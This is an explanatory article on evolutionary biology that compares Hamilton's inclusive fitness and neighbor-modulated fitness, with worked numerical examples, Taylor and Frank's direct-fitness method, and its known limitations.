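# Inclusive Fitness and Neighbor-Modulated Fitness: Two Ways of Accounting for Social Selection

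## What are the two ways of counting fitness when organisms affect one another?

Neighbor-modulated fitness and inclusive fitness are two ways of calculating how natural selection acts on behavior that affects the reproduction of other organisms. A standard example is a bird's alarm call, which probably puts the caller at some extra risk but lowers the risk to a neighbor that had not noticed the hawk. To find out whether calling will spread, a biologist can pick one bird and add up the effects of its own calls and its neighbors' calls on its number of offspring. That sum, plus the number of offspring the bird would have had without any calling, is its neighbor-modulated fitness. Alternatively, the biologist can add up the effects of the bird's own calls on its own and its neighbors' numbers of offspring, weighting each effect on a neighbor by how closely the two birds are related. That sum,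 plus the same baseline, is the bird's inclusive fitness. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton named both quantities in a 1964 paper, and evolutionary biologists still use both.

An allele is one of the alternative forms of a gene. Fitness is reproductive success, counted here as the number of offspring that reach adulthood. The actor is the individual whose behavior affects an individual's reproduction, and the recipient is the individual whose reproduction changes. One animal can be both. For example, a bird whose alarm call raises its own risk of death is a recipient of its own behavior. Altruism, in the biological sense, is behavior that lowers the actor's own reproduction and raises another individual's, regardless of motive.

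The link between fitness and evolution is an equation that George Price published in 1970. Taylor, Wild and Gardner (2007), in *Direct fitness or inclusive fitness*, write it as

ΔḠ = Cov(G, W) / W̄

Here G is the frequency of an allele within one individual (in an organism with a single copy of each gene, 1 for a carrier and 0 for a non-carrier), W is that individual's fitness, and the bars mark population averages. The allele becomes more common exactly when carrying it is positively correlated with having more offspring across the population. This short form of the equation assumes fair inheritance, meaning that no allele gets into more than its share of eggs or sperm. The equation does not show why carriers have more offspring, which the two ways of counting fitness are used to explain.

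### The puzzle of costly help

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, noted that almost all the models of selection then available could not explain the evolution of a trait that, on average, disadvantages the individuals that have it. If those models were complete, he wrote, species would show no behavior more social than mating and parental care, but much more social behavior exists in nature. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, introduces the problem with species in which some individuals never reproduce, and with insects whose bad taste can affect a predator only after it has eaten one.

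Ronald Fisher had seen part of the answer to the second case decades earlier. Frank (2013) recounts in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* that Fisher pointed out that larvae living in groups are probably siblings, so when a predator kills one, it learns to avoid the others. Fisher estimated that protecting a sibling has half the selective value of protecting the larva itself, but a brood may contain many siblings.

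Hamilton turned this kind of remark into a general theory, starting from parental care. A gene that makes parents feed their young can spread because each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying a copy. A full sibling has the same chance, a half-sibling has a one-quarter chance, and a cousin has a one-eighth chance. Offspring are therefore special mainly because they are close relatives, and a gene for helping other relatives should be able to spread for the same reason.

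The fractions are Hamilton's first measure of relatedness, r, which is the expected share of a relative's genes that are copies of the actor's genes, inherited from a common ancestor. In 1970 he replaced it with a statistical measure, the regression of the recipient's genotype on the actor's. Frank explains that r translates the actor's deviation from the population's average gene frequency into the recipient's deviation. If an allele's frequency in its carriers' partners exceeds the population average by half as much as its frequency in the carriers does, r is one half. For a random member of the population, r is zero.

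If helping reduces the actor's offspring by c and gives the recipient b extra offspring, an allele that causes it spreads when rb > c. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. For each offspring the actor loses, a full sibling must gain more than two, a half-sibling more than four, and a cousin more than eight.

### Hamilton's two quantities

In Hamilton's model, every individual starts with the same basic unit of reproduction. Its neighbor-modulated fitness is that unit, plus the effect of its own genotype, plus the total of the effects its neighbors have on it, where any of these effects can be negative. Neighbor-modulated fitness thus separates the individual's own offspring number into contributions from different causes. Birch (2016), in *Hamilton's Two Conceptions of Social Fitness*, warns against treating it as a new name for Darwinian fitness in the ordinary sense, because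 the ordinary concept does not assume that offspring number can be separated in this way.

The term for the neighbors' effects is awkward to calculate. Neighbors' behavior depends on their genotypes, so to find how much help carriers get, a biologist must first work out how likely their neighbors are to be carriers too. In animals with two copies of each gene, r alone is not enough for this. A parent and its child share exactly one copy by descent. Two full siblings share both copies with probability 1/4, one copy with probability 1/2, and neither with probability 1/4. Both relationships have r = 1/2, but a carrier's siblings and a carrier's children have different mixtures of genotypes, and the calculation generally depends on the whole mixture. It also depends on the allele frequencies in the population. Hamilton expected the formula to be "rather unwieldy", so he tried something else.

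The alternative was to follow the effects that an individual causes. Suppose an actor gives a relative some extra offspring. A fraction r of that gain goes to copies of the actor's own genes. The rest, 1 − r, goes to other genes in proportion to their existing frequencies in the population, so it does not favor one allele over another. The direction of selection can therefore be found by adding up only the fractions given by r. Hamilton called the basic unit plus this relatedness-weighted sum of effects inclusive fitness. The sum includes the actor's effect on itself at full weight and excludes others' effects on the actor. He also showed that in his model, as long as individuals do not harm their neighbors, selection raises the population's average inclusive fitness. From this he argued that organisms should behave as if trying to maximize their inclusive fitness.

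Birch attaches a different picture of altruism to each quantity. In the picture for neighbor-modulated fitness, relatedness is a source of correlated interaction. Bearers of the allele for helping tend to have helpful neighbors, so they may have more offspring than non-bearers despite the cost of helping. In the picture for inclusive fitness, relatedness is a source of indirect reproduction. The helper loses some representation in the next generation through its own offspring and gains some through its relatives' offspring.

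Inclusive fitness is no longer as clearly the more convenient quantity as it was in 1964. Theorists now have simpler methods for calculating neighbor-modulated fitness, and Scott and Wild (2023) report in *How to make an inclusive-fitness model* that it has become the preferred tool for building models. Theorists usually calculate with neighbor-modulated fitness and then explain the result in terms of inclusive fitness.

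### The table of effects

A small table shows how the two counts are related. Suppose three full sisters, A, B and C, live in a large population, and each would have four offspring if nobody helped. A gives up one offspring to help B, who then has three more. B does the same for C, and C helps nobody. Each column holds the effects one sister causes, and each row holds the effects one sister receives.

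| | Actor A | Actor B | Actor C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient A | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Recipient B | +3 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Recipient C | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Column sum, weighted by relatedness | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | |

Neighbor-modulated fitness is the baseline plus a row sum. B receives +3 from A and −1 from herself, which makes 4 + 2 = 6, and 6 is the number of offspring B has. Inclusive fitness is the baseline plus a weighted column sum. A's effect on herself counts in full, since her relatedness to herself is 1, and her effect on her sister counts by half, which makes 4 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. In Birch's notation, where s_ij is the effect of actor j on recipient i, r_ij is the relatedness between them and a is the baseline, the two formulas are

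neighbor-modulated fitness of i = a_i + Σ_j s_ij

inclusive fitness of j = a_j + Σ_i r_ij s_ij

The first sum is taken over actors and the second over recipients, but both use the same nine numbers. Taylor and colleagues therefore describe inclusive fitness as a re-allocation that credits each effect to the actor instead of the recipient. Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, likewise treats the two approaches as two ways of grouping the parts of a single partition of fitness.

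The two methods can give very different totals for an individual. The sisters' neighbor-modulated fitnesses are 3, 6 and 7, and their inclusive fitnesses are 4.5, 4.5 and 4. A and B behaved the same way and have the same inclusive fitness; B has twice as many offspring only because A helped her. C helped nobody and has the most offspring. Selection depends on averages over all carriers and all non-carriers, so this family's offspring counts alone, which make helping look disadvantageous, can't show whether selection favors it. Calculating those averages requires knowing how often helpers are themselves helped.

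### A worked example

Suppose the members of a large population meet in pairs. Each member has one copy of the relevant gene and is either a helper or a non-helper. The baseline is again 4 offspring. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and increases its partner's by 3. Relatedness between partners is 0.5, and helpers make up 20% of the population.

The first step is to calculate how often each type meets a helper. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, describe the chance that a partner helps as the population frequency of helpers, shifted up or down by relatedness. For a helper, that chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, because half the time the partner is of the same type through common ancestry, and the other half it is a random draw. For a non-helper, only the random draw can produce a helper, so the chance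 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. These figures fit the statistical meaning of r, because a helper is 0.8 above the population average of 0.2 and its partner is on average 0.4 above it, which is half as much.

Neighbor-modulated fitness follows from the offspring that individuals have in each kind of pair. A helper has 6 offspring with another helper and 3 with a non-helper. A non-helper has 7 with a helper and 4 with another non-helper. The averages are

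helpers: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8

non-helpers: 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.3

In a mixed pair, the non-helper does much better than the helper, 7 against 3. Helpers still do better on average because they are six times as likely as non-helpers to be paired with a helper.

The inclusive fitness calculation is shorter. A helper starts with a baseline of 4, loses 1, and gets credit for half of the 3 offspring its help adds to its partner's total, which makes 4.5. A non-helper has no effect on its partner, so it stays at 4.0. The calculation does not depend on who the partner is or what it does.

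| | Helpers | Non-helpers | Gap | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor-modulated fitness | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Inclusive fitness | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

Both calculations give the same difference between helpers and non-helpers, rb − c = 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. In the inclusive fitness calculation, this follows directly from how the sum is set up. In the neighbor-modulated calculation, it follows because helpers lose 1 unit of fitness by helping but are more likely to receive the benefit of 3, by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is r. The two calculations agree well beyond this example, but only under certain conditions.

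The two measures have different averages. The population produces 4.4 offspring per head, since a fifth of its members each add a net 2 offspring to the total. Average inclusive fitness is only 4.1, because it leaves out half of the benefit of 3 that each of these helpers provides (0.5 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.3). Hamilton called the omitted part the diluting effect. It consists of offspring that carry alleles in the same proportions as the whole population, so it doesn't affect which allele increases, but it does slow the increase. By Price's equation, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Dividing this by the true mean of 4.4 gives a rise of about 0.018 in one generation, from 20 percent helpers to 21.8 percent. Dividing by 4.1 would overstate the rise. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, cite the diluting effect as evidence that the two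 quantities are not interchangeable, and complain that technical papers often treat them as synonyms.

Hamilton's switch to inclusive fitness lets biologists find the direction of selection without knowing how common the allele is. If helpers make up 0.6 of the population instead of 0.2, a helper meets another helper with probability 0.8 and a non-helper meets one with probability 0.3. Neighbor-modulated fitness then rises to 5.4 for helpers and 4.9 for non-helpers, while inclusive fitness stays at 4.5 and 4.0.

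If relatedness is instead zero (r = 0), everyone has the same 0.2 chance of a helpful partner. Helpers then average 3.6 offspring and non-helpers 4.6, and their inclusive fitnesses are 3.0 and 4.0 respectively. By both measures, helpers' fitness is lower by 1.0, the cost of helping, as models before Hamilton had led biologists to expect.

### A trap in the names

The literature uses "direct fitness" in two senses. In the older and still common sense, it is the own-offspring part of inclusive fitness. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier 2016) defines inclusive fitness as the sum of a direct component, through the actor's own reproduction, and an indirect component, through the actor's effects on others. The second sense goes back to *How to make a kin selection model* (Taylor and Frank 1996), which used the term for a method of calculation that works from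 the recipient's side. Taylor and colleagues explain that the method is called "direct" because the formula comes directly from Price's equation. Many theorists have since used "direct fitness" as another name for neighbor-modulated fitness as a whole.

In the worked example, a helper's direct fitness is 3 in the first sense (the baseline minus the cost) and 4.8 in the second, which includes the help it gets from its partners. Readers therefore have to check whether an author who uses the term "direct fitness" includes benefits from neighbors.

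"Personal fitness" is another name for the recipient's count. Kramer and Meunier list it beside "direct" as an alternative to "neighbor-modulated". *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops*, a 2022 article on plant breeding, uses "personal" fitness for the recipient's count and "direct" effect for a plant's effect on its own reproduction. Of the three terms, only Hamilton's own, neighbor-modulated fitness, has no second meaning. On the actor's side, inclusive fitness is distinct from the inclusive fitness effect. In the example, a helper's inclusive fitness is 4.5, but the inclusive fitness effect of helping is 0.5, and the sign of the effect determines whether helping spreads.

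Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019) stress in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* that a relative's offspring count toward an actor's inclusive fitness only if the actor's own behavior brought them about. Adding all the relatives' offspring, discounted by relatedness, to the actor's own would count the same offspring once for its parent and again for each of the parent's relatives, making any organism with a large family look fit.

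## How does Taylor and Frank's recipient-centered method work?

The worked example above compared two fixed types, helpers and non-helpers, but many social traits vary by degree, such as how much food an animal shares or how fast a parasite multiplies inside its host. For these traits, biologists usually look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a behavior that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone shows it. If an individual's fitness W depended only on its own trait value x, finding the ESS would take routine calculus. Fitness would peak at the stable value x*, where the slope dW/dx is zero, so biologists would solve dW/dx = 0 to find x*.

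Relatives complicate this because an individual with an unusual trait value is likely to have relatives nearby with the same value, and their behavior affects its fitness too. With their direct-fitness method, published in 1996, Taylor and Frank showed that ordinary differentiation still works if two steps are added. The first accounts for relatedness. The second accounts for reproductive value and is needed only when the behavior affects individuals of different sexes or ages. According to Taylor and Frank, theorists had generally thought that differentiation was unworkable for interactions among kin without special techniques such as the Price equation.

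### The derivation

Taylor and Frank start with a population in which everyone has the same genetic value x* for the trait. They change one randomly chosen copy of the gene to a slightly different value x, along with all the copies that relatives inherited from the same ancestor. They then work out how the fitness of an individual with the changed gene varies with x. This individual is the recipient, and the actors are the individual itself and its neighbors.

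Write the recipient's fitness as W(y, z), where y is its own behavior and z is the average behavior of its group. The biologist chooses this function to describe the case at hand. By the chain rule of calculus,

dW/dx = (∂W/∂y)(dy/dx) + (∂W/∂z)(dz/dx)

Here ∂W/∂y is the rate at which fitness changes with the recipient's own behavior, holding the group's average fixed, and ∂W/∂z is the rate at which it changes with the group's average, holding the recipient's own behavior fixed.

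The other two slopes are a problem, because y and z are not strictly functions of x. A gene in one individual does not determine what its neighbors do, although the two may be correlated. Taylor and Frank therefore replace dy/dx and dz/dx with regression coefficients, β_yx and β_zx. These are the slopes of the straight lines that best predict an individual's behavior, and its group's behavior, from its gene. Dividing the whole expression by β_yx then gives

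∂W/∂y + R ∂W/∂z, where R = β_zx / β_yx = Cov(z, x) / Cov(y, x)

R is relatedness in the statistical sense, here calculated from behavior as well as genes. Dividing by β_yx does not change the sign of the expression, because β_yx is positive whenever a higher genetic value produces more of the behavior. Selection increases the trait where the expression is positive and reduces it where it is negative. To find a candidate for the stable value, the biologist sets y and z equal to x*, sets the expression to zero and solves for x*.

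We can check the method on the helpers from the previous section. Let y be the probability that an individual helps and z the probability that its partner does. Fitness is then W = 4 − y + 3z, so ∂W/∂y = −1 and ∂W/∂z = 3. With R = 0.5, the expression equals −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, the same advantage as before. It stays positive however likely individuals are to help, so selection raises the probability of helping until everyone always helps.

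### Why the variation has to be small

The least obvious step is the replacement of derivatives with regression coefficients. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, reach the same result by a route that makes the assumptions easier to see. They approximate the fitness function near x* by a flat surface, which in the notation used here is

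W(y, z) ≈ W(x*, x*) + (∂W/∂y)(y − x*) + (∂W/∂z)(z − x*)

They then put this approximation into the Price equation. Quantities that are the same for every individual have no covariance with the gene, so they drop out and leave

Cov(W, x) ≈ (∂W/∂y) Cov(y, x) + (∂W/∂z) Cov(z, x)

Dividing by Cov(y, x) gives Taylor and Frank's expression. Lehtonen and Otsuka point out that the 1996 derivation treats the neighbors' behavior as if the individual's own trait caused it, when in general the two only covary. They regard this as a computational trick that gives the right result. The difference between causing and covarying matters again when the method is interpreted as a question about choice.

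The flat surface is accurate only close to x*, so the method requires small variation. Suppose fitness includes the product yz and the population is at y = z = 0.5, where the product is 0.25. If an individual and its group both deviate upward by 0.01, the true product is 0.2601 and the approximation gives 0.26. If both deviate by 0.3, the true product is 0.64 and the approximation gives 0.55. The error is the product of the two deviations, which is negligible when both are small. Therefore, even when the fitness function is not a sum, small variation produces additivity, the condition that fitness is a sum of separate effects, each due to one actor.

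Scott and Wild defend the assumption on empirical grounds, arguing that most traits depend on many mutations that each have a small effect. They also cite Fisher's geometric argument that a very small random mutation has about an even chance of moving a population closer to its optimum, while a large one is likely to overshoot, especially when the population is already near the optimum. The mutations that spread should therefore usually differ only slightly from the versions they replace.

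The method can still work when variation is larger. Taylor and Frank show that if y and z follow a joint normal distribution, the expression still predicts the change in the trait, as long as we replace the two derivatives with their averages over the population.

### Competition inside a protocell

Taylor and Frank's first example concerns protocells, the primitive cells in which early replicating molecules may have lived. A replicator gains by outcompeting the others in its cell for resources, but overuse of those resources slows the division of the whole cell. The fitness function is

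W = (y/z)(1 − cz)

where y is the replicator's competitiveness and z is the average competitiveness in its cell, counting the replicator itself. The first factor is the replicator's share relative to its neighbors. The second is the productivity of the cell, which falls at rate c as average competitiveness rises.

At y = z = y*, the two derivatives are

∂W/∂y = (1 − cy*) / y*

∂W/∂z = −(1 − cy*) / y* − c = −1 / y*

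The first is the replicator's gain from taking a larger share. The second combines two losses that come from more competitive neighbors, who take more of the existing resources and also reduce the total. The expression to set to zero is therefore

(1 − cy*) / y* − R / y* = 0

which gives cy* = 1 − R. The left side is positive when y* is below this value and negative when it is above, so selection pushes the population toward it from both directions.

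With c = 1 and five replicators in each cell, R is 1/5 if the replicators are unrelated, because each makes up a fifth of its group. The stable competitiveness is then 0.8, and each replicator's fitness is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the average relatedness between different replicators is 0.75 instead, R is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. The stable competitiveness is then 0.2, and fitness is 0.8, four times as high.

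The unrelated replicators would all do better at a competitiveness of 0.2, but selection wouldn't keep them there. A single mutant with competitiveness 0.3 would raise its cell's average to 0.22 and have a fitness of (0.3/0.22) × 0.78 = 1.06, compared with 0.8 for replicators in unaffected cells. If three of the mutant's four neighbors also carry the mutation, as they would on average in the related group, the cell's average rises to 0.28. The mutant's fitness is then (0.3/0.28) × 0.72 = 0.77, which is below 0.8, so the mutation doesn't spread.

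Frank (1998), in *Foundations of Social Evolution*, presents the case c = 1 as perhaps the simplest model of the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals overexploit a shared resource, leaving everyone worse off. He applies the same reasoning to parasites. A parasite that multiplies faster infects more new hosts per day, but the parasites in a host together determine how soon it dies, so close relatedness among them favors slower multiplication. In Frank's model, once the numbers of hosts and parasites have settled down, the number of uninfected hosts has no effect on the stable level of virulence. He finds this surprising at first glance, since plentiful hosts might seem to reward faster transmission. Transmission does get extra weight while an epidemic is spreading.

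### When relatedness depends on the behavior

In the protocell example R was a given number. In Taylor and Frank's second example the behavior itself changes R. Patches of habitat each have room for N breeding females, who reproduce asexually and have many offspring. Each mother sends a fraction y of her offspring to other patches, and a fraction c of these die on the way. The survivors compete with the offspring that stayed home for the N places on each patch. The method gives

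y* = (R − c) / (R − c²)

where R is a female's relatedness to a random breeder on her patch, including herself. More dispersal mixes the families and lowers R, so this equation alone does not give the answer. The biologist also has to calculate how R depends on dispersal and solve the two equations together.

If half of all dispersers die, Taylor and Frank's full solution predicts that a mother who breeds alone on her patch will send away two thirds of her offspring. The stable fraction falls to about 42 percent with two females per patch and about 10 percent with ten. An offspring that stays home competes partly with its own siblings, so its mother loses less by sending it away. This effect weakens as more unrelated females share the patch.

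### Individuals of different classes

Counting every recipient equally, as we have so far, is incorrect when a behavior affects both sons and daughters, or both juveniles and adults, because an extra unit of fitness may contribute more to future generations in one class than in another. The reproductive value of an individual or class is its expected share of the ancestry of the distant future population. Taylor and Frank write c_j for the reproductive value of class j as a whole (unrelated to the costs above). It is the probability that a gene picked at random in the distant future descends from one in a class-j individual today. An individual's reproductive value is c_j divided by the number of individuals in class j.

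In bees, ants and wasps, for example, males develop from unfertilized eggs, so a male gets all his genes from his mother, while a female gets half from each parent. If we trace a gene back through many generations, we find it in a female twice as often as in a male, so the class weights are 2/3 for females and 1/3 for males. In species where both sexes inherit equally from two parents, each weight is 1/2.

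The biologist writes a separate fitness function for each class of recipient, scaled so that all have the same value when everyone behaves alike, and adds them up with these weights:

W = Σ_j c_j W_j

As before, the biologist differentiates each W_j by the chain rule and replaces each slope with the relatedness between that kind of actor and that kind of recipient. A mother may be related differently to her sons and her daughters, so sons and daughters get separate coefficients. Taylor and Frank work out the case in which all the actors belong to one class. If a gene affects the behavior of several classes, they treat each class as a separate problem.

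A behavior may also change one part of an individual's fitness and not another, such as a mother's fertility but not her survival. Taylor and Frank handle this by counting survival as a kind of reproduction. Suppose a two-year-old female has five offspring that live to the next year and has a probability s of surviving herself. In the calculation, she dies and leaves five one-year-olds and s three-year-olds. Taylor and Frank halve the count of any offspring to which she contributes only half the genes, then weight each count by the reproductive value of its class. They apply this approach to juveniles that help their mothers.

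Treating the weights as fixed simplifies the calculation and still gives the correct equilibrium condition, even though a mutant that behaves differently may also be distributed differently among the classes, and its carriers may have different reproductive values. The exact measure of a rare mutant's success is the long-run growth rate of its copies, which depends on its behavior, its distribution among the classes and its carriers' reproductive values. Taylor and Frank prove that for small deviations in behavior, the changes in class frequencies and reproductive values cancel out of the derivative of that growth rate. The remainder has the same sign as the derivative of W with the weights held constant.

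### Sons and daughters

The third example in the 1996 paper shows how much bookkeeping the method can save. Several mated females breed on each patch, and their offspring mate at random within it. Some of the young mated females then disperse, at a fitness cost, and all the young mated females compete for breeding sites. The trait is the share of resources a mother puts into sons.

Taylor and Frank write one fitness function for a random daughter and one for a random son, each depending on the mother's allocation and the average allocation on the patch. They weight the two by the class reproductive values, differentiate, and insert the relatednesses. The resulting condition is easy to interpret. An extra breeding daughter benefits her mother directly and also provides a mating for a male on the patch, who may be the mother's relative. But she may take a breeding site from another female born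 on the patch, and that female and her mate may also be the mother's relatives. An extra son gains matings, but he takes them from other males on the patch, including his brothers.

Theorists could have derived this condition by listing all of these effects from the mother's point of view. Taylor and Frank say that this is not at all easy, because one has to think of every displaced competitor in advance. The direct-fitness method's fitness function already includes the displaced competitors, as competition for mates and sites, and differentiating it produces the corresponding terms.

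In a simpler version of the problem, daughters do not compete with their relatives for breeding sites. If both parents also contribute equally to offspring of both sexes, two unrelated mothers sharing a patch should each put 25 percent of their resources into sons. With ten mothers the figure is 45 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the number of mothers grows.

### Why theorists adopted it, and what Frank added

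Before 1996, the actor-centered calculation was the standard tool for modeling kin selection, but it had a reputation for difficulty. Scott and Wild quote the biologist John Maynard Smith, who called inclusive fitness "an absolute swine to calculate". They credit Taylor and Frank's paper with revolutionizing how theorists model social evolution, because its method accounts for all the fitness effects automatically and applies broadly without complicating the models.

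Taylor and colleagues attribute the difference in difficulty to where each method starts. An inclusive fitness calculation starts with a list of the separate effects of one individual's behavior, so the modeler must already have broken fitness down into those effects. The direct-fitness method starts with a whole fitness function, which the modeler differentiates to obtain the separate effects. Similarly, in *Foundations of Social Evolution*, Frank advises modelers to write down an individual's own reproductive success and maximize it, rather than start from Hamilton's rule and look for costs and benefits to fit into it. The rule can then sometimes help to interpret the answer.

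The 1996 method used a single coefficient, R, for two different quantities, which Frank (1997) separated in *Multivariate Analysis of Correlated Selection and Kin Selection*. The first is the correlation between the behavior of social partners, which determines what kind of neighbors an individual with a given trait tends to have. The second is the fidelity of transmission, or how reliably a gain in some part of fitness passes the trait to the next generation. In the sex-ratio problem, the first is the similarity between the allocations of mothers on a patch, and the second is a mother's genetic connection to her sons and daughters. Frank derived the separated version from the Price equation and extended it to any number of traits and classes.

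Frank considers this form more general than inclusive fitness because partners' behavior may be correlated for reasons other than shared genes, such as a common environment. But a common environment does not always matter to the method, which uses the covariance between a mother's gene and her neighbors' behavior. If warm weather makes all the mothers on a patch produce more sons, whatever genes they carry, it correlates their sex ratios but adds nothing to that covariance. If neighbors copy each other's behavior, however, a mother's gene does predict what unrelated neighbors do, so the correlation contributes to the covariance. The most debated cases are interactions between species.

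Frank's treatment of several traits at once is useful when individuals can adjust to their circumstances. He takes up a model in which an animal may become sterile, or even die, to help a sibling. Its fitness is

W = 1 − y + b(1 − y)z

where y is its own probability of making the sacrifice, z is its sibling's, and b is the benefit to a survivor whose sibling made the sacrifice. The method gives a stable probability of (Rb − 1) / (b(1 + R)). For full siblings and b = 4, this is only one in six. Sacrifice remains rare because help is wasted on a sibling that has sacrificed itself too.

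If the smaller and larger siblings can evolve different probabilities of making the sacrifice, selection can lead, with the same relatedness and benefit, to a population in which one of the two always makes it and the other never does. This requires the genes for the two traits to be sufficiently independent, so the division of roles may not evolve if genes that promote sacrifice in small siblings also strongly promote it in large ones.

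### Fitness functions without a flat approximation

All of these results require the flat approximation to be accurate near x*. Schonmann, Boyd and Vicente (2012), in *The Taylor-Frank method cannot be applied to some biologically important, continuous fitness functions*, show that it can fail no matter how small the deviations are. A function of one variable has a straight-line approximation at any point where it is smooth. A function of two variables can be smooth along every straight line through a point and still not lie close to any flat surface near that point. Such a function is not differentiable there, and the chain rule does not apply.

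Their main example is a repeated game. Members of a group contribute to a common good over T rounds. In each round, a contribution costs the giver c per unit, and an individual receives b times the average contribution of the others. A rare mutant contributes slightly more than everyone else in the first round. It keeps giving the extra amount only if at least a fraction θ of the others did the same. Let q be the fraction of the others who are mutants. Per unit of extra contribution, the mutant's advantage is

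v(q) = −c + bq if q is below θ

v(q) = T(−c + bq) if q is θ or more

If W were differentiable, v(q) would be a straight line. Here it jumps at θ, and making the extra contribution smaller does not remove the jump, because the jump depends on how many neighbors are mutants, not on how much extra they give.

Relatedness is then not enough to predict the outcome. Take groups of five with c = 1, b = 3, T = 10 and θ = 0.5, and suppose that on average a quarter of a mutant's neighbors are mutants, so R = 0.25. If every mutant has exactly one mutant among its four neighbors, each has an advantage of −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and the mutation disappears. Suppose instead, with the same R, that a quarter of the mutants have only mutant neighbors and the rest have none. The average advantage is then 0.25 × 10 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = 4.25, and the mutation spreads. In a game with a single round, the average advantage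 would be −0.25 in both populations.

Schonmann and colleagues replace the usual condition with a more general one, that the average of v(q) over all the groups in which mutants find themselves must be positive. This is still a recipient-centered calculation, and it reduces to Hamilton's rule when v is a straight line. It requires more information, because the biologist must know how mutants are distributed among groups as well as the average. For one model of groups linked by migration, they find that when the number of rounds, T, is large, the mutation spreads if −ln(1 − c/b) < R ln T. If b is three times c, R must exceed about 0.09 with 100 rounds, compared with one third in a single round.

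It is uncertain how often this problem arises in nature. Schonmann and colleagues cite experiments on microbes in which fitness does not change linearly with the share of cooperators, but they acknowledge that selection in those experiments may have been strong, so the results may not apply to very small deviations. Their argument from repeated games is more direct, because behavior that depends on how many others cooperate is common in models of social animals, especially humans.

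### What a zero slope leaves open

Even where W is differentiable, a zero slope only identifies a candidate for a stable value. Fitness could be at a minimum there, so the biologist has to check that nearby deviants do worse. Scott and Wild add that the method can't by itself distinguish an ESS from a branching point, a trait value toward which a population evolves before splitting into two coexisting types. It also can't find stable mixtures of different alleles or track the exact associations between alleles at different genes. These tasks require a model of how genotype frequencies change over generations, with more assumptions about the genetics.

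The method also compares each behavior only with slightly different behaviors. In Frank's book, a simple game gives each player a payoff of 1.2 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. A population of cooperators and a population of non-cooperators both resist small deviations, although everyone does better in the first. To find out whether a population could move between these states, a theorist has to study mutations with large effects or some outside force that changes how common cooperation is.

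## How is inclusive fitness calculated from the actor's side?

Unlike the direct-fitness method, an inclusive fitness calculation tracks how one individual's behavior changes the reproduction of everyone it affects. Hamilton described the calculation as two adjustments to the number of adult offspring an individual actually has. The biologist first removes the part due to the individual's social environment, leaving the number it would have had without its neighbors' help or harm. The biologist then adds the individual's own effects on its neighbors' offspring numbers, each multiplied by the individual's relatedness to that neighbor.

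Sister B in the table of effects had six offspring, three of them because of A's help. Subtracting those three leaves three. B's own help gave C three more offspring, which count half, adding 1.5, so B's inclusive fitness is 4.5, as before.

Hamilton's equations use averages over all individuals with a given genotype, and he called these averages the inclusive fitnesses of types. The average benefit b therefore has to allow for missed opportunities to help. For example, a carrier of an allele for helping siblings may have no sibling within reach.

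### What to strip

Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, argue that Hamilton's definition requires removing only the social effects that deviate from the population average. Everyone faces the average level of competition, so it can stay in the calculation. Removing every effect of other individuals would make it impossible to study behavior such as leaving a crowded birthplace, whose advantage depends on competition. But when nearby relatives share an individual's unusual allele, the effects of their unusual behavior on that individual must be removed. In many models of altruism, the background population does not help at all, so the biologist removes all the help an individual receives.

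Wild and West write the result as

inclusive fitness = w̄ + (β₀ + rβ₁)Δz

Here w̄ is the population's average fitness and Δz is the difference between the actor's behavior and the average behavior. Per unit of that difference, the actor's fitness changes by β₀ and the recipient's by β₁. For costly help, β₀ = −c and β₁ = b, so the expression in brackets is rb − c.

### One actor for each effect

Stripping prevents double counting. In the earlier worked example, helpers had 4.8 offspring on average, including those they owed to their partners' help. If we add 1.5 for the help they give without removing the help they get, the total is 6.3, compared with 4.3 for non-helpers. The difference of 2.0 is four times the true advantage of 0.5. The error can also make helpers appear fitter when they are less fit. With a benefit of 1.5 instead of 3, helpers would still be ahead by 0.5 in the unstripped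 count, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25.

Wild and West describe a case in which it is easy to count the same help twice. In some species, young adults delay their own breeding to help raise others' offspring. When they eventually breed, they may have helpers of their own who carry the same alleles. This later help belongs in the later helpers' inclusive fitness, because they cause it. A biologist who also credits it to the original helper will overestimate the advantage of cooperative breeding, as population-genetic analysis confirms.

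Because each effect has exactly one actor, inclusive fitness is a causal quantity that measures the difference an individual's behavior makes. In the worked example, a helper that stopped helping would still receive its partner's help, so its inclusive fitness leaves that help out. The biologist has to supply the causal assumptions. Wild and West, for example, estimate β₀ and β₁ by regression but assume from the start that behavior causes the changes in fitness. Credit is also harder to divide among several actors when their effects do not simply add up.

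### Who belongs on the list?

Inclusive fitness is easy to calculate when the recipients are obvious. Taylor, West and Wild (2010), in *Inclusive Fitness in Evolutionary Modelling*, give the example of an actor that loses c and provides b/3 to each of three relatives. The effect is −c + 3 × r(b/3), or rb − c. It is harder to know whether the list of recipients is complete. In *WD Hamilton*, a recorded interview, Maynard Smith said of inclusive fitness, "It's awfully easy to get it wrong." In *Inclusive fitness in finite populations* (2017), Peter Taylor reports that his later work disproved an assumption about inclusive fitness in a paper he co-wrote in 2012.

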